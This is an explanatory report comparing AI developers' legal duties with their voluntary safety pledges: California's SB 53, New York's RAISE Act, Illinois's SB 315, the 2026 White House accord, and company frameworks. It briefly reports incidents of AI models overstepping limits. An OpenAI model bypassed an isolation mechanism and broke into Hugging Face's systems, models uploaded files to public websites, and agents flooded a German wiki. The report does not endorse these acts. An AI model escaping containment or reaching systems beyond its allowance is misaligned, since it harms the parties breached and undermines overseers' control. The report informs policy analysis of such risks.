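# Statutory duties and voluntary commitments of AI developers

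## What statutory duties and voluntary commitments are

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence have two kinds of obligations. Legislatures impose statutory duties and attach a penalty or other consequence to breaking them. Voluntary commitments are public promises by the companies to do things that no AI law requires of them, often made at a government's urging or after something has gone wrong. Both have multiplied since 2023, and governments disagree about how to combine them.

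The reporting of dangerous incidents shows the difference. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* committed the company to tracking, investigating and disclosing cases of misalignment, roughly meaning model behaviour that the developer did not intend. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that OpenAI will disclose a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases will take longer, with no fixed limit. An OpenAI research lead told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting "voluntarily" because the industry had no explicit disclosure standard.

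California had enacted a reporting requirement almost a year earlier. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, gives a developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. (The wording is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in a database of AI laws.)

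OpenAI's promise covers many more events than California's statute, which counts four things as critical safety incidents: tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers, adjusted during training, that define the model) that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. Most of what OpenAI disclosed in September, such as models uploading files to public websites, injured nobody and could qualify only under the deception clause, if at all. OpenAI also promises to disclose events publicly, whereas California's public records law exempts the reports the state receives. However, OpenAI can withdraw its promise at any time.

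### Four questions to ask of either

In this report, a *statutory duty* is something a law requires of a developer, with a stated consequence for failing to do it. A *voluntary commitment*, or pledge, is a public promise by a company that no AI law required it to make. How much either is worth depends on who owes it, exactly what they owe, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach.

| | OpenAI's reporting promise | California's SB 53 (incident reports) |
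|---|---|---|
| Who owes it? | OpenAI | Any developer that trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations of computing |
| What exactly? | Public reports of misaligned behaviour, within six or twelve business days in the simpler cases | A report to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if life is at imminent risk |
| Who checks? | OpenAI's own safety and alignment teams; employees can take a disagreement to senior leadership | The Office of Emergency Services reviews reports; members of the public can file them too, and the law protects whistleblowers |
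| What follows a breach? | No stated penalty | For large developers, a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, if the state's Attorney General sues |

The second question is harder than it seems. In 2026, AI agents filled a German wiki with messages, and OpenAI confirmed its role. The company had already signed a European code with deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of agents' messages fits neither category cleanly.

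California's SB 53 is weaker than readers might expect a law to be. The state's office works mainly from what developers send it, and the statute does not give it the power to inspect a model.

The two sorts of obligation differ most on the last question. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House document that *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls and independent audits. President Trump described it as "morally binding", but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

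Some obligations are hard to classify as statutory or voluntary. In October 2026 the White House's AI task force told developers that they must disclose incidents immediately, as Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. This demand was not a statutory duty, because Congress had passed no AI law to back it. The practices that three federal agencies published within days, on preparing for incidents and responding to them, are also voluntary. A *code of practice* combines a voluntary commitment with a legal duty. It is a detailed document that companies may sign to show how they meet a broader legal duty, which binds them whether or not they sign.

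### Five kinds of duty

AI laws, and bills that failed, contain five kinds of duty:

- to publish: in California a developer must post a transparency report, with the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them, no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model;
- to report: New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, allows 72 hours for reporting a safety incident;
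- to follow a process: California's large developers must review their safety rules at least once a year, and must comply with them;
- to give access to testers: Illinois's SB 315 requires evaluation by an outside party;
- to prevent harm: California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, contained a "kill switch" provision for the full shutdown of models that passed certain risk thresholds.

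The New York and Illinois examples and the account of SB 1047 come from *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The paper compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes up to June 2026. Its history of the testing duty shows that legislators find it hard to keep the more intrusive duties. Early versions of New York's RAISE Act required outside evaluation, but the legislature removed the requirement before the governor signed the bill. California added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. Both states now require developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

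A *process duty* is a legal requirement to take certain steps and record them, whatever the result. A developer can publish, report, follow its process and admit testers without fault, and still release a model that hurts people. A *duty of care* requires reasonable steps to prevent harm, and a court or regulator may decide that a developer's steps were inadequate even if it took every one it had planned. The preamble to SB 53 acknowledges that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care", but the operative clauses contain no general duty to do so.

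### Compute and revenue thresholds

Nobody can measure how dangerous a model is before it exists, so legislators who want to regulate the most dangerous models use a *compute threshold*, an amount of calculation used in training above which a law applies. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. A company that exceeds it is a *frontier developer*. If the company also has annual revenue of more than $500 million, it is a "large frontier developer" and has considerably more duties.

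Computing power is a crude but convenient proxy for capability. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and sets three criteria for them: a company should be able to determine before training whether the law will cover it, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the answer. Computing power meets the first two criteria fairly well, since a developer has to budget for a large training run in advance. The revenue test keeps the heavier paperwork on firms that can afford it, in line with the act's stated aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

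A hypothetical company spends 8 × 10²⁵ operations on a model's original training and another 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model improves by trial and reward. Neither figure alone reaches the compute threshold, but the California act counts later modifications along with the original run, so the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ makes the company a frontier developer. If its revenue last year was $200 million, it is still below the revenue threshold.

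This company must publish a basic transparency report for each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents, refrain from materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and leave its safety staff free to go to the authorities. It does not have to publish a safety framework, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, or send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. If a corporation with $400 million in revenue bought it, these three duties would also apply from the following year, because the act counts the revenue of affiliates.

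There is an oddity here. The clause on civil penalties covers only *large* frontier developers. Our imaginary company has a plain legal duty to report an incident and, under that clause, faces no fine for keeping quiet, which strains the definition of a statutory duty given above. (Remedies under other laws remain open.)

Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated. The California legislature acknowledged in the act that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may eventually pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. The European Union is less exposed to this problem because, according to CSIS, its thresholds are lower than the American ones and it can designate a smaller model directly if the model poses a systemic risk.

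### What a safety framework contains

The main duty that applies only to large developers is to publish a *safety framework*, a document in which the developer explains how it assesses severe risks and what it will do about them. SB 53 lists ten subjects for the framework, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the safeguards that then apply, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, the response to incidents, and the risks of using a model inside the company before releasing it.

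OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy both SB 53 and the European code, is a typical example. It covers four categories of risk: cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Most of these have ascending tiers. For cyberattack, a Tier 1 model gives help comparable to public resources, or material help with known methods of attack. A Tier 2 model removes bottlenecks for small organisations, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A Tier 3 model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or can plan and carry out a novel attack when given only a goal.

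Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs tests as proxies for these capabilities. A score at a preset threshold suggests that the model may have reached a new tier, and the company then looks for further evidence, for example from human experts who red-team the model or from outside evaluators. It assesses the risk that remains with its safeguards in place. If that risk is acceptable, OpenAI may release the model and records why. If not, it withholds the model until added safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The rest of the document covers incident response, the protection of weights, reports on each model, internal responsibilities, and a yearly review.

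This leaves much to OpenAI's discretion. The company decides what level of risk is acceptable and says only that it "may" seek the views of outside experts. Its approach to manipulation is still exploratory and has no tiers. An outsider could fairly easily check whether OpenAI ran the tests it describes, but it is much harder to judge whether the company set the right thresholds, and SB 53 does not require anyone to do so.

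In addition to the framework the law requires, OpenAI keeps an older, voluntary one called the Preparedness Framework. The voluntary framework may define catastrophic risk differently, does not depend on legal compute thresholds, and covers cases where the company's practice goes beyond the law.

### The first pledges to governments

The promises came before the laws. In July 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, set out the contents. The companies would:

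1. test their models by attacking them, with their own staff and with outsiders (red-teaming);
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights;
4. reward outsiders who find vulnerabilities;
5. develop ways to mark or trace AI-generated content;
6. report publicly on their models' capabilities, limits and safety;
7. prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
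8. build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges.

The July version of the commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so it covered no released product on the day of signing. The September version applied to models more powerful than each signatory's own best. The companies meant the commitments to last until regulation on the same subjects came into force. Nobody set up a way to monitor them, and only the sixth required companies to tell the public anything. This is partly why the signatories averaged just 53% when Wang and colleagues later graded them on public evidence.

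The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and were more specific. In the text that the British and South Korean governments published, signatories agreed to produce safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the point at which a risk becomes intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. CSIS counts 20 signatories and ranks the Seoul text as one of the two lightest of the nine schemes it compared.

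The Seoul text is light, but it shares its core with the statutes. CSIS found four obligations in all nine schemes: write a safety framework, assess the risks, reduce them, and publish the framework. In its findings in SB 53, the California legislature acknowledged that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. To a large extent, the state added a standard form and a penalty to an existing promise.

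Governments have nevertheless continued to collect pledges. In November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety, which promises shutdown mechanisms. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the Call lacks teeth. The ten Dumfries House Principles followed in early December, after a meeting with King Charles III produced them. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft among the signatories.

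### Four views

People who agree that AI developers should assess and disclose severe risks disagree about how much the law should require. Some would rely mainly on voluntary commitments, as the White House did in its September accord. Others want laws that hold developers to their own published rules, as California's SB 53 does by penalising large developers that break their own frameworks. The European Union sets broad duties in law and leaves the detail to a code of practice. The most demanding position is that developers should have a legal duty to prevent harm and that a regulator should be able to stop a release. SB 1047 went some way towards that before Newsom vetoed it, and CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York had kept SB 1047's shutdown provision.

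## The case for voluntary commitments

The Trump administration is the most powerful supporter of relying on voluntary commitments. President Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, credits America's lead in AI to the industry's talent and to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Some support also comes from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Its paper *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono 2026) describes the White House accord of September 2026 as a positive step in many ways, but one that leaves questions unanswered.

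### Why supporters prefer promises to laws

Laws take years to pass, while AI models change in months. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) states, "New capabilities emerge faster than agencies can promulgate rules." BBB National Programs runs self-regulation schemes for American industries, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but some evidence for it comes from Congress. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in September that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier report by the House AI task force, according to Duball. By contrast, the six companies in the September accord signed it on the day they met Trump.

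This is a good argument against writing technical detail into statutes, but a weaker one against giving an agency the power to make and change rules. The executive branch, at least, can act quickly. In June the government restricted Anthropic's newest models ten days after Trump signed his order.

Supporters also argue that developers know their models best. The people who train a model have its internal records and know which tests it nearly failed, while an outside inspector starts without that knowledge. Trump told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", because they are so complex. But expertise inside a company helps only if the company acts on it. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal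 safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI's staff knew enough to raise the alarm but could not make their superiors act on it.

Voluntary commitments are also easier to revise than statutes. If a legislature picks the wrong compute threshold, developers must follow it until the legislature amends the law. Companies can change a shared standard at their next meeting, though they can also loosen it.

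A company can also make one voluntary commitment that covers its work in every country. A developer that sells the same model everywhere would like one set of rules, but American states have already set different deadlines for reporting incidents.

Supporters' last argument is about China. They fear that heavy rules would give away the American lead, since American law binds American developers and does little to slow Chinese ones. Even Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down, said after the White House meeting that the companies must work together to win the race and "win safely". This argument seems weaker than the others, because a safety test that delays a release by a month does so whether a law or a promise required it. A promise may be less of a burden, since the company chooses the test and skips some paperwork. Beyond that,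 a promise helps in a race mainly because the company can drop it when a rival gets close, which is also when a rushed release is most likely.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026 puts this view into practice more fully than any other American document. Its formal title is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, but it is also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The accord is two pages long, one of them for signatures, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

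Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) lists the company signatories: Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Brockman is OpenAI's president; its chief executive, Sam Altman, was speaking at the company's developer conference that day. Amazon and Microsoft, which both signed the 2023 White House commitments, did not sign. Trump also signed, although all the obligations fall on the companies.

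The companies promise "four layers of controls and audits". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the wording:

1. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It will also ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
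2. It will "empower an internal team" to make sure that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. It will "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess whether the controls work.
4. It will designate an independent committee of its board of directors. The committee will receive reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and will ensure that the company fixes what they find.

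A recent failure shows how the layers should work together. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the model had bypassed an internal mechanism for isolating it from the web. Under the Joint Commitment, that mechanism is a first-layer control. OpenAI's internal team should check it, an outside evaluator should check it again, and the board committee should hear about any weakness and make sure it is fixed. The committee would also hear from the staff who run the controls, so they could bypass executives who ignore warnings. These checks are an improvement and suit the failure that the New York Times described.

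However, none of the four layers requires a company to tell the victim, the government or the public. The signatories say the layers will give "each company, its customers, and the public" confidence in the technology, but the audit reports go to the company's own board.

Large companies already use a similar structure for their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. But in accounting, the outside auditor works to published standards and signs an opinion that investors can read, and a public body inspects the auditors of listed companies. The Joint Commitment names no standard for an AI audit, and its signatories have not committed to one. Deutscher mentions one candidate, a framework that the start-up AIUC developed with advice from AI companies and more than 250 executives at large American firms.

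The Joint Commitment also has no compute threshold or other test of what counts as a frontier model. It does not define "robust" controls or an "independent" committee. The latter definition is particularly important at Meta, where Zuckerberg is both chief executive and chair of the board. There is no deadline for setting up the layers or for fixing a fault. Most importantly, unlike the Seoul commitments of 2024, it sets no level of risk at which a company must stop. It concerns whether controls are "operating as intended", so a company could comply even if its controls were too weak.

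In remarks to reporters, Trump called the accord "morally binding". He also compared it to "a constitution" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". In practice, "morally binding" seems to mean that a company that broke its word would lose face with the president, its customers and the other signatories. No court could order a company to appoint an auditor based on the accord alone, and Mascellino confirms that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Losing face matters somewhat more here than it would under an anonymous industry code, because six named executives signed in front of the press, but the public can only shame a company for a breach it hears about.

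The signatories are cautious about future legislation. They write that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or ...", and that they will carry out the steps whether or not a law requires them, but they do not commit to supporting a bill. Basu found that participants were already reading the accord differently. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, presented it as companies "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump's leadership. The accord's wording may still matter in later debates, because a company that has called outside audits "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone" will find it awkward to tell Congress that they are unworkable.

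The four questions from the previous section show what has changed since the White House last collected promises on this scale.

| | White House commitments, 2023–24 | Joint Commitment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes it? | Sixteen companies | Six companies |
| What exactly? | Eight promises, including testing, sharing information and reporting publicly on models | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside audit and a board committee |
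| Who checks? | Nobody in particular | The company's own team, an outside evaluator it engages, and its board |
| What follows a breach? | No stated penalty | No stated penalty |

The third row is where the Joint Commitment is better. On the second row it is arguably worse, since the public report has gone.

### Voluntary testing before release

Companies have also promised to let the government test their models. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release, for testing and joint research. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. No law required either company to sign, though that may change. Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development?* (2026) describes the Great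 American AI Act, a draft bill from two members of Congress that would give CAISI the power to make rules and oversee audits.

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a second route, which concentrates on cyberattack. It works in stages:

- The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) explains that this process also sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
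- The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before passing the model to other "trusted partners".
- Those partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.
- Meanwhile a clearinghouse under the Treasury helps companies and the government to find software flaws, fix them and distribute the patches.

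The order requires no licence or permit, and Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) notes that it expressly disclaims any authority to require one, or to require clearance before release. The White House also said in a social media post that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) still treats the order as substantive, describing it as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release and pointing to the means of carrying it out, particularly the NSA's classified benchmarks.

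These arrangements are hard to reconcile with Trump's remark about how difficult it is for outsiders to examine a model. For cyberattacks, at least, the government has its own experts and expects them to learn something useful within a month.

It is doubtful that a month is enough. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) compares the order with a May draft, which allowed the government up to 90 days. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days. Haug Partners, another law firm, thinks 30 days may be too long for a company competing for market share and too short for adequate testing. It also expects disputes over which models the order covers. Outsiders will not be able to settle these disputes because the benchmark is classified. The order's threshold would not meet California's criteria for thresholds, which include outside verification.

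### The restrictions of June 2026

On 12 June, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's latest models, limiting which foreigners could receive them. BBB National Programs attributes the decision to concern about what the models meant for cybersecurity. Haug Partners cites a 1 July news report that the government had lifted the controls from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

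The June testing scheme is still voluntary, since no AI law requires a developer to take part. But a company deciding whether to hand over its next model now knows that the government can use a different law to disrupt the launch. Haug Partners suggests this may be a reason to engage early. The restrictions therefore help the case for voluntary commitments in one respect, because they answer the complaint that a company loses nothing by refusing to cooperate.

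They damage the case in another way, because supporters present promises as the light and flexible alternative to regulation, and Anthropic got a sudden restriction instead. Under a statute, the company would at least have known in advance what it had to do and what would happen if it did not. The order also does not protect a developer that cooperates. BBB National Programs points out that it contains no safe harbour, meaning a rule that shields a company from liability if it follows a named standard. A company could give the NSA its full 30 days, fix every flaw the NSA found, and still face export controls the following week.

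Developers faced real pressure in the summer of 2026, but it came from official discretion. Discretion suits a government that wants flexibility, but it is less attractive to a company planning a release or to outsiders who want to know whether the government treats all developers alike.

### One standard across borders

The Paris Call in November and the Dumfries House Principles in December show both the appeal and the limits of the argument about borders. Microsoft and Mistral, a French developer, could sign the Paris Call without waiting for their legislatures to agree, and a treaty with the same coverage would have taken years. OpenAI and Anthropic have now signed both pledges and the Joint Commitment. But the three set different standards. The Joint Commitment is about audits and board committees, while the Paris Call adds shutdown mechanisms. A company that signed all three has to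 reconcile them, which is the problem that voluntary commitments were supposed to avoid. No Chinese company signed the Joint Commitment, so it does not put signatories on equal terms with Chinese developers either.

*G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, reports that AI company leaders at the G7 meeting asked the assembled countries to share some of the work of oversight with them through a common framework for setting standards. The commentary favours accepting the offer, provided that governments and civil society help write the standards and somebody can enforce them.

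The best-known American model for an AI standards body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates the country's brokers and is funded by them. It writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine them or bar them from the business. Supporters of self-regulation want something close to this, with industry experts writing detailed rules and revising them as the market changes. However, federal law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA and approves most of its rules. Brokers therefore cannot escape a fine by resigning and carrying on as before, whereas AI developers could unless Congress made membership compulsory. An AI standards body with FINRA's powers would need a statute, so it belongs as much with the mixed approaches in the next sections as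 with voluntary commitments.

### Who could enforce a promise

The main objection to all of these schemes is that nobody outside the companies can enforce them. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that the Joint Commitment leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, goes further in a comment that Duball quotes. He thinks only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers will reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of the developers' unsafe decisions.

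Trump replied that existing agencies would catch wrongdoers, naming the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. That works for people who use AI to commit crimes, but it does little about a developer that tests carelessly and breaks no law until something goes wrong. Duball noticed that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency that can act against companies for deceptive claims. Private lawsuits are also possible, and OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach, but they too come after the damage.

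BBB National Programs argues that voluntary standards often become the reference point when regulators and courts later decide what conduct is reasonable. The federal government's voluntary framework for managing AI risk has already become a common reference point. If outside audits became normal among the six signatories, a seventh developer that skipped them might have trouble justifying that to a judge.

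The strongest defense of the Joint Commitment is that there was probably no federal alternative to it in September 2026, because Trump opposes federal legislation on AI safety and Congress is at an impasse. An unenforceable promise to hire an auditor is better than no promise, provided it does not make a law less likely. Zuckerberg defended the Joint Commitment along these lines, telling reporters that it was not "the only thing we will ever do".

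This argument supports making voluntary commitments while there is no law, but it is a weak argument against having a law, and some of the companies agree. On the day Trump signed the June order, OpenAI called for mandatory evaluations and wrote that "the world needs more than voluntary commitments". A careful developer has a commercial reason to want mandatory evaluations. If it delays a model to fix a fault and its rivals do not delay theirs, it loses customers to them, and it cannot use a voluntary commitment to make them wait.

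## The case for laws that hold developers to their own published rules

While a careful developer cannot make its rivals wait, a legislature can require all developers to follow the safety rules they publish. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that does this. Each law requires developers to publish their own safety frameworks, follow them, tell the truth about them and report serious incidents to the state. Legislators choose the subjects a framework must cover, and the company decides what to promise on each.

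### How SB 1047 became SB 53

California's legislature first passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of that later bill written for legislators before the final votes, SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards, a way to shut the whole system down, and reasonable measures to prevent critical harm. The bill would also have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk, required outside audits, and created a Board of Frontier Models to set standards for the audits.

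SB 1047 tied its fines to the cost of the computing used to train a model. A developer whose model killed or injured someone, damaged property or posed an imminent risk to public safety could have owed up to 10% of that cost, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. If the computing cost $100 million, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. He objected that it judged models by their size and cost, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public "a false sense of security". He wanted rules based on evidence, and commissioned a working group to propose some. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment.

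In its June 2025 report, the group drew a lesson from the tobacco industry, which had hidden what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. AI developers also know more than anyone else about the risks of their products, so the group recommended making them share that knowledge.

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, put some of this into law, but amendments weakened it before it passed. In July 2025 it still required yearly outside audits from 2030, a date the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said would give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. By September, amendments had removed the audit requirement to address opponents' concerns. The maximum fine had fallen from $10 million to $1 million, and the revenue threshold for large developers had risen from $100 million to $500 million. The Attorney General could no longer adjust who was covered, and contractors were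 no longer protected as whistleblowers.

### What SB 53 requires

The central duty applies only to large frontier developers. The text held by AGORA requires them to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

Catastrophic risk is defined narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition would not cover sixty deaths caused one at a time by a chatbot's bad medical advice, or harm from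 information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere.

Besides thresholds, safeguards and security, the framework has to cover how the company:

- incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices;
- reviews its risk assessments before it releases a model or uses one extensively inside the company;
- decides when to update the framework;
- makes sure that its own staff carry the framework out.

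If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

A large developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results with each new frontier model. It must cover how much outside evaluators were involved and what else the company did to fulfil its framework. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless the company made them in good faith and had reasonable grounds. A developer that skips a promised test therefore has to admit it, leave a gap in a required document, or lie, which is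 a further violation.

Developers must report incidents within 15 days, but the theft clause requires them to report stolen model weights only if someone dies or is injured. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary of the reports, without company names.

#### Whistleblowers

SB 53 gives the state no power to inspect developers, so the state depends heavily on people inside the companies. The act protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not stop them from telling, or punish them for telling, the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe.

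Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for complaints. Anyone who uses it gets a monthly update, and the company's officers and directors see the complaints every quarter, except those accused in a complaint.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A court can block the retaliation while the case continues and make the company pay the legal fees of an employee who wins. Engineers outside the safety teams have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

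#### How the framework becomes binding

Under SB 53's penalty clause, a large developer can owe up to $1 million for four kinds of breach. Three concern missing documents, false statements and unreported incidents. The fourth applies when a company "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", so the state can sue a company for breaking rules it wrote itself. Without that provision, SB 53 would only require disclosure, and a company could publish an excellent framework and ignore it.

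Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, New York and Illinois also expressly bar private lawsuits over violations of their acts, but California does not.

It is less clear which document the state can enforce when a company has more than one, as OpenAI does. OpenAI would presumably argue that the state can enforce only the Frontier Governance Framework, which the company wrote to comply with the law, and not its voluntary Preparedness Framework. But the act defines a framework broadly, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, and the Attorney General could reply that the Preparedness Framework fits that description too. If the narrower reading is right, a developer can prevent the state from enforcing its most ambitious promises by putting them in a separate document.

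### What New York and Illinois add

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a different kind of law from California's, but the final version is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports. The amendment also cut New York's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

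New York's deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter. The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, gives a developer 72 hours from when it concludes that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second condition stops a company from gaining time by delaying its conclusion. If engineers find convincing evidence in the logs on a Monday morning, the report is due on Thursday morning, even if the internal investigation will take a month.

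New York also has a dedicated office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a statement naming its main owners and contacts for officials. It must renew the statement every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. The penalty for failing to file is only $1,000 a day, so a company that ignored the rule for a year would owe $365,000 plus its unpaid share of the costs.

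More importantly, the office can make rules, including rules that require further reports or publications. California left changes of that kind to its legislature.

The office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026, as Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. Governor Hochul suggested then that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". On 17 November the state's Attorney General, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

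Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Registration and incident reporting start in January 2027. The duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor both start on 1 January 2028, so the first auditors will have a short record to examine.

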